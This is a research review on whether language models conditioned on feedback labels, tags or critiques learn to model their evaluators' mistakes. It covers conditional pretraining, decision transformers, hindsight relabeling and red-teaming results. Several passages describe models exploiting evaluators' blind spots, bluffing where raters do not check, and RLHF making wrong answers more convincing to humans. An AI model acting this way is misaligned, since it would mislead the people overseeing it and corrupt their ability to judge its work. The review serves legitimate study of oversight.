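# Does Conditioning Language Models on Feedback Labels Teach Them to Model Their Evaluators?

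## What it would mean for a language model to model its evaluator

Language models learn to write by predicting text. Some training methods also use verdicts from an evaluator, which may be a human rater, a learned scoring model, a classifier or a rule-based checker. Developers attach each verdict to its text as a feedback label and train the model to predict text that fits the label. They can then give this label-conditioned model the label for "approved" and have it write text to match. It is an open question whether this training also gives the model an internal picture of its evaluator, including the evaluator's mistakes. The question has several meanings that need separate answers.

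A rater who checks answers to factual questions in a hurry might approve correct answers but also many wrong ones that sound confident. A model trained on her labels might learn what correct answers look like and treat her mistakes as noise, or it might learn only that approved answers sound confident. It might also learn which errors she catches and which ones she misses when the answer sounds confident. Wrong answers that sound confident are her blind spot, meaning a kind of output that an evaluator systematically misjudges.

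Real raters can be swayed by an assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so when answers were assertive and less so when they were cautious.

### Prediction, conditioning and reinforcement learning

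A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers use a huge body of text to adjust the model's weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so formal prose becomes more likely after "Dear Sir". Training on feedback labels uses this. Suppose developers put a token meaning "good" before every text the rater approved and a token meaning "bad" before the rest. Through ordinary next-token training, the model learns what text tends to follow each token, and a user who wants the kind of text the rater approved starts the prompt with the "good" token.

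In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. Conditioning instead includes the same sort of judgment in the language model's input, and the model still only predicts text.

A reward model can learn the hurried rater's bias toward confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Any model trained on labels from such a reward model would learn the same bias.

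*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how optimization can exploit evaluators' blind spots. The experiment measured separately whether an answer was correct and whether a person with three minutes to check it would accept it. After RLHF with a reward model built from general user preferences, acceptance of answers about long passages rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had become more convincing, but that alone does not show whether it represented its evaluators at all, because reinforcement can strengthen a persuasive habit without the model representing the person it persuades.

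### Four claims in one phrase

"The model models its evaluator" can mean any of the following claims, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples again use the hurried rater.

1. The model's probabilities imply the evaluator's verdicts (an implicit evaluator). Example: a sentence is likelier after "good" than after "bad", and from the difference an observer can calculate that the rater would probably approve it.
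2. The verdicts are readable from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text (a decodable representation). Example: a simple classifier takes the activations for an unlabeled answer and predicts what the rater would say.
3. That representation causes the model's behavior (a causal representation). Example: researchers push the activations toward "approved" and the model drops its caveats.
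4. The model represents the evaluator's verdict as distinct from the truth, so it can act on the evaluator's mistakes (a distinct representation). Example: the activations register both that an answer is wrong and that this rater will approve it, and the model writes the answer.

A model with only an implicit evaluator can already reproduce the rater's mistakes. Some approved texts contain confident errors, so a model that imitates approved text will write some too, even without any knowledge of the rater. Researchers can inspect a decodable representation, but it doesn't affect the model's output unless later computations use it. A causal representation can steer the model toward approval, but if it is a single blended notion of "good text", the model can't identify the errors that this rater will miss. To exploit the rater deliberately, the model needs a distinct representation of the rater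 that also drives its behavior. Such a model could answer accurately where the rater checks and bluff elsewhere. This possibility is also the closest to reward-seeking, which is behavior that changes with a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

Relevant information can be easy to decode from a model's activations and still play no part in what the model does. This is an old problem for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations to find out what information they carry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but caution that its presence supports only limited conclusions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw a similar distinction between meanings of "representation". In the loosest sense, an internal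 state represents anything it carries information about. A stricter sense requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, and the strictest requires the system to use it.

According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosopher Harding requires that activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and also that the activations be capable of misrepresenting the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of the first two conditions but rejects the third. The misrepresentation condition is easy to misapply to evaluators. A model misrepresents a rater when it registers approval for an answer she would reject, not when it correctly registers her mistaken approval.

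*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a representation that is both decodable and causal, but it leaves open whether that representation is distinct. The researchers generated 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden criterion, such as "include a metaphor", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and looked at passages in which the assistant had just worked out the criterion. They subtracted the average activations before the text met the criterion from those after it, which gave them a direction in activation space. On 25 criteria not used to construct it, the direction separated "before" tokens from "after" tokens with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing activations one way along the direction made the model persist with its approach to math problems, and pushing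 them the other way made it backtrack more often.

In those conversations, though, the assistant received +1 exactly when its text met the criterion. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as an estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed, but an estimate of whether the user will approve would also fit the same conversations.

### Quality and the evaluator's opinion of quality

That ambiguity arises wherever an evaluator is right. For the hurried rater, the cases look like this:

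| Answer | Correct? | Approved by the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, sounds sure | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, hedged | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong, hedged | No | No |
| Wrong, sounds sure | No | Often |

In the first three rows, a probe for correctness and a probe for approval train on identical labels, so high accuracy there can't show which of the two a probe detects, however many examples the researchers collect. The labels differ only for confident errors, in the last row, and even there a probe that predicts approval may be detecting the tone of the answer. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would add a second useful row, because they also give lower scores to correct answers that contain hedges.

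*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions about the vault from answers that humans wrote after watching the video. The reporter could become a direct translator, which puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the video. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The two give the same answers whenever the humans judged correctly, so training on those cases does not favor the honest reporter. Training on cases the humans got wrong favors the simulator, because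 it reproduces their mistakes.

This argument is about what training can distinguish and isn't based on measurements. It applies only partly to feedback labels, because the reporter has to produce the verdict, while a label-conditioned model is given the verdict and has to produce the text.

How much a learner could gain by tracking the evaluator instead of the truth depends on how far the evaluator's judgments are from the truth. Wen and colleagues measured this for computer programs. Their evaluators had ten minutes per program and tended to write a few simple tests, so the researchers approximated them with a crude rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between the humans themselves. Anyone trying to predict these evaluators would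 therefore have done modestly better by tracking what they check than by tracking whether the program works.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that a language model can keep someone's belief apart from the facts, at least in short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor's belief then matches the facts only if she sees the swap. The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which move information between positions in a text. Probes on many heads could identify the true state of affairs. Most did no better than chance at identifying the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

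Zhu and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along the direction for "the character believes this and it is false". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, but accuracy on stories where the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing along a random direction left accuracy on the false-belief questions at 33%.

This is the closest existing analogue to a distinct representation of an evaluator, with Noor in the rater's place. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that such belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. The survey also reports that performance on these tests is brittle under small changes of format. A larger difference is that the stories state who saw what, whereas a model trained on feedback labels would have to infer from thousands of unexplained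 verdicts what the rater fails to notice.

A model can also role-play someone with mistaken views while its own representation of the truth changes little. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical characters, including a Darwin who accepts the luminiferous aether. They then scored the characters' false beliefs with a truth probe, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores by only 0.05. The same might hold for a model that produces text to fit a mistaken rater, but the study did not train models on verdicts.

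The probe did respond to the character in one respect. Its scores shifted in favor of falsehoods the character would have endorsed, relative to matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reviews similar criticism that a truth probe may pick up which beliefs are commonly held, or an evaluation from some other perspective. A researcher who compares a "truth" probe with an "approval" probe could be comparing two probes that each track a mixture of truth and approval.

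### What labels could add to a pretrained model

Pretraining already gives models a good deal of information about how people judge and make mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 25 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioral experiments and measured how well models predicted those responses. Base models, which have only been pretrained, beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and newer base models did better than older ones.

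*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found the same pattern in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. Across 120 pairs of base and aligned models, the base model predicted human choices better by nearly ten to one. The aligned models predicted better in one-shot textbook games, which suggests that base models do better where people depart from textbook play.

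Neither team studied people rating text, so applying their results to raters is an inference, though a reasonable one. It complicates any finding that a probe can decode approval from a label-conditioned model, because the model may have learned this information during pretraining, before it saw any labels. The labels might only have tied the "good" token to a notion of human approval that the model already had.

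Labels can add more when the evaluator differs from people in general. Binz and colleagues described each participant to the model by age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, and the predictions for that person hardly changed (effect sizes ran from −0.02 to 0.02). Fine-tuning on people's recorded responses worked better, and the resulting model, Centaur, predicted responses in new tasks better than before fine-tuning (effect size 0.28). Feedback labels are also recorded responses, so they could teach a model things about a particular rater that a description would not. General knowledge of people is less help in predicting the verdicts of a classifier or a rule-based checker with its own odd blind spots, so the model would have to rely more on the labels.

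## Training with score tokens and target returns

The simplest way to give a language model feedback labels is to write them into its training text. The technique began with labels unrelated to approval. CTRL, a language model from 2019, learned from text with control codes attached, and users began a prompt with the code for the kind of text they wanted. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable by Design* that the codes came from the natural structure of web text. A code might reflect a document's web address or the section of Reddit it came from.

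A code of that sort identifies where a text came from. No one judged the text, so a model trained on such codes has no evaluator to learn about. If developers replace the code with a score, the training procedure stays the same, but the label now depends on whoever or whatever gave the score.

### Requesting a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model with the same architecture as GPT language models on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots, labeled with scores instead of sources. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent acts and training strengthens the actions that led to reward. A decision transformer only learns to predict the recorded actions, given how much reward followed.

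Each time step in a recording becomes three tokens, in this order:

1. the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from this step to the end of the episode
2. the state, such as the image on the game's screen
3. the action that the player took

The recordings are complete, so the researchers can work out every return-to-go before training starts. The model reads the return-to-go and the state, then predicts the action. Chen and colleagues did not find that performance improved when the model also predicted states or returns.

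At test time no one knows how the episode will end, so the user supplies the return they want. If they ask for 90 points, the model receives that number and the opening state, and it outputs an action. If the action earns 10 points, the program subtracts them, and the next return-to-go is 80. This repeats until the episode ends, so the target is always the reward still needed to reach 90.

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, and on every task the return the model achieved correlated highly with the target. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong and in two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In some Atari games, including Seaquest, the researchers could also request a higher return than the best episode in the training data had earned, which they take as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the model played Seaquest very weakly, averaging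 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

A model that can reach a requested score has learned something about how actions relate to scores. But in these tasks the environment's rules define the reward, so there is no separate standard by which a score could be wrong. The results don't show what a model would learn from a scorer that makes mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the decision transformer was doing more than copying the best recordings by comparing it with imitators trained on only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. On the robot tasks, which had plenty of data, the imitators averaged 56.7 and the decision transformer 56.1. In the Atari experiments, which used just 1% of the available recordings, the decision transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout and the imitator 28.5. Poor episodes still contain information about how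 a game works, and a model with return tokens can learn from them without reproducing the poor play later.

The model also needed to see earlier steps. When it could see only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. One hypothesis in the paper is that the history lets the model identify which player produced the recording. If so, the model was inferring something about an unseen player from the player's behavior. A model that learned about an evaluator from the evaluator's verdicts would be doing something similar.

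Researchers soon applied the idea to text. Quark (2022) sampled text from a language model, scored the samples, and sorted them into bands by score. It fine-tuned the model on the samples, each with a token for its band attached, then used the top band's token to generate new samples and repeated the process. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places Quark in the same family as the decision transformer. SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2023, gave the model several ratings at once, such as helpfulness and humor, so users could set each one separately.

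### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Quark and SteerLM both adjust a model that has already learned from unlabeled text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pretraining. Their method, conditional training, has four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one with an automatic evaluator.
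2. Turn each score into a reward, which is higher for better text. Put a "good" token before every segment whose reward reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token before the others.
3. Train the model on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" token and block the "bad" token.

For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and tags c₁ to cₙ, training maximizes

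log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise.

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence, R is the reward and t is the threshold. Standard pretraining maximizes the same quantity without the tags. The tags are part of the sequence, so the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. Earlier work usually attached one code to a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better. They left about 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general abilities.

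The "good" token is a cruder target than a return-to-go. It is one of two labels rather than a number from a range, and it describes only the next sentence or line, so there is no running total from which to subtract rewards as the text goes on.

The experiments covered three tasks, each with its own evaluator. The evaluators' scores measure faults, so the reward R is the negative of the score in the last column:

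| Task | Evaluator | Score for each segment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | Detoxify, a classifier that learned from online comments | Probability that the sentence is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which combines pattern-matching rules with a model that spots names | Items found per character |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | Violations per character |

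The "human preferences" in the paper's title therefore reached the model only indirectly. No person rated the training text, and the style checker only applies fixed rules. This makes it easier to study whether models learn about their evaluators, because researchers can rerun all three programs on any text and could find out exactly where each one goes wrong, which is much harder with a human rater.

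Each model had 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The text for the first two tasks came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and the code came from GitHub.

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and averaged their scores. The model with standard pretraining scored 0.0141. The model with conditional training, starting from the "good" token, scored 0.0011, about one-thirteenth as high. Its score was still falling when training ended.

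Detoxify supplied both the training labels and these test scores. A model would therefore get a low score if it had learned to write harmless sentences, or if it had learned to write offensive sentences that Detoxify misses. Harmless writing probably accounts for most of the drop, since most text that a toxicity classifier passes is harmless. But the figure of 0.0011 doesn't measure how much offensive text Detoxify missed. Human ratings of the same samples would have helped to estimate that.

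The threshold also matters. For toxicity, it was a probability of about 0.00056. In replies to readers' questions, the researchers said that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" token. The other 95% got "bad", and these must have included many sentences that no reader would object to. Tiny differences in Detoxify's score determined which token a harmless sentence got, and it is hard to see what human judgment those differences could reflect. To predict the tokens accurately, a model would have to learn about this particular classifier as well as about offensive language in general.

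The researchers also said that the models tend to write toxic text after the "bad" token. They added that "bad" text is not always bad, because the label covered so much of the data. They had not systematically compared the model's abilities after the two tokens. For personal information and code style, they set the threshold at zero, so a segment counted as "good" only if the checker found nothing wrong with it. "Good" therefore meant "among the most harmless 5%" in the toxicity experiment and "no detected faults" in the other two.

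### Adversarial prompts

Samples without a prompt show how a model behaves when nothing pushes it toward bad text. Korbak and colleagues also red-teamed the models, searching for prompts that draw out bad behavior. They started with a pool of hostile prompts. In each of ten rounds, they gave InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, four of the more successful prompts as examples, had it write 20 more, and scored the target model's responses to them. The conditional model received the "good" token before the hostile prompt.

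After ten rounds, the conditional model's average scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than the standard model's. However, every model's scores kept rising and had not leveled off by the end.

Results for the most successful individual prompts are more mixed. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the standard model led to an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, with the worst prompt scoring 0.058 against it and 0.036 against the standard model. That prompt was a list of five email addresses. Such a list is very likely to continue with another address, and one "good" token at the start was apparently too weak to prevent it.

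### Filtering the data and adding labels late

Developers who only want approved text could delete everything else before training. Korbak and colleagues tested this by training several times over on roughly the best-scoring quarter of documents. Filtering had the best or second-best scores on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. But it reduced general ability, which the researchers estimated by how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3 or, for code, a related model. On personal information and code style, filtering had the largest loss of any method.

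Conditional training stayed close to standard pretraining on most measures of ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 71.4 with conditional training and 72.1 without it, and the personal-information models averaged 72.5 with it and 72.1 without it. Conditional training did worse on programming problems, where filtering matched or outperformed it. The comparison with filtering isn't entirely fair to filtering, because the filter accepted or rejected whole documents while the tags applied to single sentences.

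As in the Atari experiments, rejected text is worth keeping because it contains useful information and the label can keep the model from imitating it. Training on labeled text could also teach a model more about its evaluator than filtering would, because the model sees both accepted and rejected text along with the evaluator's judgment of each. If the rejected text is filtered out, the model has little evidence of how the evaluator separates the two.

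Korbak and colleagues then tested whether tags could be introduced later in pretraining. They took models that had finished 50% or 90% of standard pretraining and trained them on tagged text for the rest. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. Under red-teaming, the model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as a late-tagged model was after one.

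These results favor early labels, but a model that starts late also sees fewer labels, so the comparison mixes timing with quantity. The models that started late also had to learn two new tokens partway through training, and their performance dropped for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, which is almost a third of the shorter run.

### Tags in larger models

Soon afterward, Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in a commercial language model, PaLM 2 (2023). According to Korbak and colleagues, PaLM 2 got good results even though only a fraction of its pretraining data carried the tokens. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, found that Google had disclosed too few details for others to reproduce the method. Google said it identified toxic text with Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, but not the length of text it scored or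 the threshold it used. Without the threshold, outsiders can't know what level of toxicity a token marked.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used the same service and tried two ways of adding its toxicity scores to the training text. One added the raw score as metadata, and the other expressed it as an instruction in plain language. An instruction uses words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, unlike a new "good" token, which starts with no meaning.

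The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tags can also be used to monitor its output. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an online commentary on the work by Korbak and colleagues, proposed a larger set of tags for traits such as deceit, anger and power-seeking. Developers would block the unwanted tags during generation but still track their probabilities. A rising probability for the deceit tag would suggest that the text was heading toward deceit. The author acknowledged that the method would depend entirely on the classifiers that supplied the tags.

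Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a system that relies on such predictions. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, inserting a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. When the model generates text, a search procedure estimates how likely the tag is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half with the highest tag probability and picks the most fluent of the rest.

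A "good" token is a request that comes before the text, while the probability of the harm tag is closer to a running estimate of how the evaluator would label the text so far. Developers can therefore use it as an implicit evaluator at every token. It also reproduces the evaluator's biases. Maini and colleagues scored their data with two classifiers and kept the more severe score, because they cared more about catching unsafe text than about avoiding false alarms. A model that learned the tags well would probably raise the same kind of false alarms.

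The paper's main result is that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model goes along with, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Tags account for only part of this drop. The researchers also rewrote harmful documents with added context, which brought the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explain why certain behavior is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Most of the remaining drop presumably came from the tags and the search procedure together. All these rates were measured after the models were trained further on school math, which tends to weaken safety training.

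In the same experiments, training only on the safest documents raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Filtering worked much better in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, but they tested small models directly after pretraining and did not measure how the models responded to harmful requests.

Maini and colleagues also compared early and late tags. The attack success rate was about 8% when pretraining included the tags and about 30% when they appeared only in instruction tuning. This agrees with the earlier finding and comes from a model more than ten times larger, though the late-tagged model again saw far fewer tags.

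Starting earlier isn't always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same set of safety measures, including tags, at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. The models that started later saw only safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, these models were generally the safest. With the search procedure that avoids the tag, the model trained with tags from the start was the safest. That makes sense if the search depends on how well the model predicts the tag, since more training with tags should improve its predictions.

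### Quality labels and wider control

Recent work has extended the method from safety to general quality. Cui and colleagues had a language model judge training documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They put the overall rating before each document as one of five plain-text labels, from "low" to "high". At test time, they put a quality label before the problem.

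The researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labeling only the math and code documents in its training data. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model with standard training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. They gave the standard model the same choice of labels at test time, so the gain did not come merely from having a label in the prompt.

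These benchmarks have known correct answers, and the judge that supplied the labels did not score the results, so they are better evidence than the toxicity scores are that the judge's approval correlated with real quality. They also show that the advantage depended on the label. In experiments that continued the training of an existing model, the label-conditioned model beat the standard one only when the prompt contained the label, and did about as well without it.

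Cui and colleagues also tried labels late in training, on a model with 12 billion parameters that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Further training on code with labels raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 59.0 to 70.0. On MBPP, another programming test, it scored 55.3 with labels and 60.0 without them. Further training on math hurt the model even with labels, lowering its score on GSM8K, a math test, from 92.1 to 87.5. Without labels, the score fell to 78.3.

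Castillo and colleagues expanded the two tokens of conditional training into 844 features derived from the internal activations of another language model. For each stretch of text, they told their 3-billion-parameter model that some features were present and others absent, and gave it no information about the rest. The features describe what a text contains, not whether anyone approved of it, so the work is closer to CTRL than to that of Korbak and colleagues and provides little evidence about evaluators.

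It does address the weakness that the list of email addresses exposed. An ordinary model infers what kind of document it is in from the preceding text, so whoever writes that text can change what the model infers. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make it continue in that style. Castillo and colleagues therefore send the features through a separate channel, which the model can read but the text can't alter. Their model responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or to direct changes to their activations. It also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods.

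Other developers add text instead of tags. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserted written reflections into selected pretraining documents and tested the idea on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Anthropic has described aligning its Claude models by first training them on invented documents that fit its written principles for Claude (synthetic document fine-tuning), then using supervised training on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and then reinforcement learning. These steps do not include conditioning on feedback labels, but a description of alignment training might not mention tags in the pretraining data.

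## Relabeling outputs in hindsight and conditioning on written feedback

The tags in Korbak and colleagues' experiments let a model learn from text it shouldn't imitate. Hindsight relabeling similarly lets a model learn from its own failed answers, by keeping each answer and replacing the instruction with one that the answer satisfies.

Suppose a model receives the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and has to count the fruits in a list of nine objects. There are six, but the model answers "5". This is wrong, but it would have been a fine response to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". Developers can replace the first instruction with the second and train the model on the new pair of instruction and answer by ordinary next-token prediction. At test time, they use only the first instruction.

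### Two relabeling methods from 2023

The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for robots and other agents that treats whatever state an agent reached as if it had been the goal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied it to language models. Their algorithm, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, repeats four steps:

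1. Give the model questions with the "correct answer" instruction and sample varied outputs.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
3. Keep the instruction if the answer is right, and replace it with the "wrong answer" instruction if it isn't.
4. Train the model on the relabeled pairs.

A model could reduce its training loss somewhat by ignoring the instruction and learning what answers look like in general. To discourage this, the researchers added a contrastive term that rewards the model for making each output more probable after its own question and instruction than after the other question-instruction pairs in the batch.

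Zhang and colleagues tested relabeling on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language-model tests, using FLAN-T5-large. Accuracy averaged about 68%, compared with 56% for training only on the correct outputs and 35% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. However, they were dissatisfied with how PPO performed even after extensive tuning. The largest gap between relabeling and the correct-only method was on puzzles in which five people swap balls. Relabeling reached 61.2%, while training on correct outputs stayed at 15.6%, the model's accuracy before training.

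The evaluator here was an answer key, so it had no blind spots for the model to learn. Zhang and colleagues also suggest instructing the model to give an answer that ranks at about the 75th percentile of a reward model's scores. This would introduce the reward model's mistakes, but they did not test it.

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a bad answer and a good one in the same context, whereas Hindsight Instruction Relabeling gives the model one answer at a time. A typical training sequence contains a question, the word "Bad", the answer that human raters rejected, the word "Good", and the answer they preferred. The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback words, and it can use the first answer when predicting the second. At test time, the prompt contains the question and a positive cue such as "Good".

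Two answers to the same question are often alike, so the model could do well by copying the first. The researchers therefore hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training.

Pairs could also make an evaluator's preferences easier to learn. If the hurried rater prefers a confident answer to a hedged one with the same content, the pair isolates her preference in tone. A model that sees the two answers in separate documents has to infer that preference from examples on many topics. This is an inference from the format of the data, since Liu and colleagues measured only the quality of the outputs.

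The pairs did improve quality. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and hired 75 people to compare summaries. The raters preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons with RLHF, preferred RLHF in 30.8%, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred Chain of Hindsight to a model trained with a single feedback label before each answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%. With smaller models, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

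Liu and colleagues also used longer phrases, such as "a better summary is", which they call natural language feedback. But they generated these phrases from the ratings with fixed templates, so the phrases contain little more information about the rater than "Good" does. When people compared summaries from models trained with and without the longer phrases, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties.

### From labels in words to free-form critiques

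Feedback in words can work better than arbitrary tokens even when it adds no information about the evaluator, because a pretrained model has already learned what the words mean. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept Quark's cycle of sampling, scoring and retraining but replaced its tokens for five score bands with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They call the method ALT. The most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt had an average score of 0.148 with Quark and 0.082 with ALT. Perspective API supplied both the labels and the test scores, so this comparison has the same weakness as Korbak and colleagues' toxicity results.

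ALT failed when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote unrestricted feedback on summaries. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and suspect this left the model being trained without a reliable signal. In a separate dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 had to choose among four fixed descriptions. Its feedback was more consistent, and the training worked.

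### The feedback-conditional policy

A year later, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, successfully trained language models on free-form critiques. They argue that reducing a critique to a score loses too much information. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8, although they describe very different answers. They call their method the feedback-conditional policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever determines the outputs.

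The first stage is offline, meaning that all the data come from a fixed starting model:

1. Sample an answer to a question from the starting model.
2. Have an evaluator write a critique of the answer.
3. Put the critique before the question, between two special markers, and train the model to predict the answer.

For a question x, an answer o and a critique c, training maximizes the average of log π(o | x, c), the log probability of the answer given the question and the critique. A model that did this perfectly would satisfy

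π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o),

where π_ref is the starting model and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the evaluator would write critique c about answer o. Suppose the starting model sounds sure in 40% of its answers and hedges in 60%, and the hurried rater writes "clear and convincing" about 80% of the sure answers and 20% of the hedged ones. The products are 0.32 and 0.12. A user who requests that critique would therefore get an answer that sounds sure about 73% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

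The second stage is online, so the model keeps learning from its own new answers:

1. Pick a favorable critique from a pool that the evaluator wrote earlier.
2. Put it in the prompt and sample answers from the model.
3. Have the evaluator write a fresh critique of each answer.
4. Train the model to predict each answer given its fresh critique, then repeat.

The last step is hindsight relabeling again. If the prompt contains praise but the resulting answer receives criticism, the criticism replaces the praise as the answer's label when it is used as an example.

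Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-base, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the evaluator. For the offline stage, they sampled eight answers per question and dropped questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. They then collected critiques of one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question.

They compared the method with two that reduce feedback to numbers. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model only on correct answers. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano supplied GRPO's scores as well, in the same responses that contained the critiques. The results below are average accuracy in percent:

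| Training | Five math benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage alone did slightly worse than rejection sampling. With both stages, the method roughly matched the best alternative on each set of benchmarks. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to matter, and results on individual tests were mixed. GRPO scored higher on the 2025 AIME, a high-school math competition (13.3% to 7.5%), and lower on the Minerva set (42.3% to 45.8%). These benchmarks have known answers, so the scores don't depend on GPT-5-nano's judgments.

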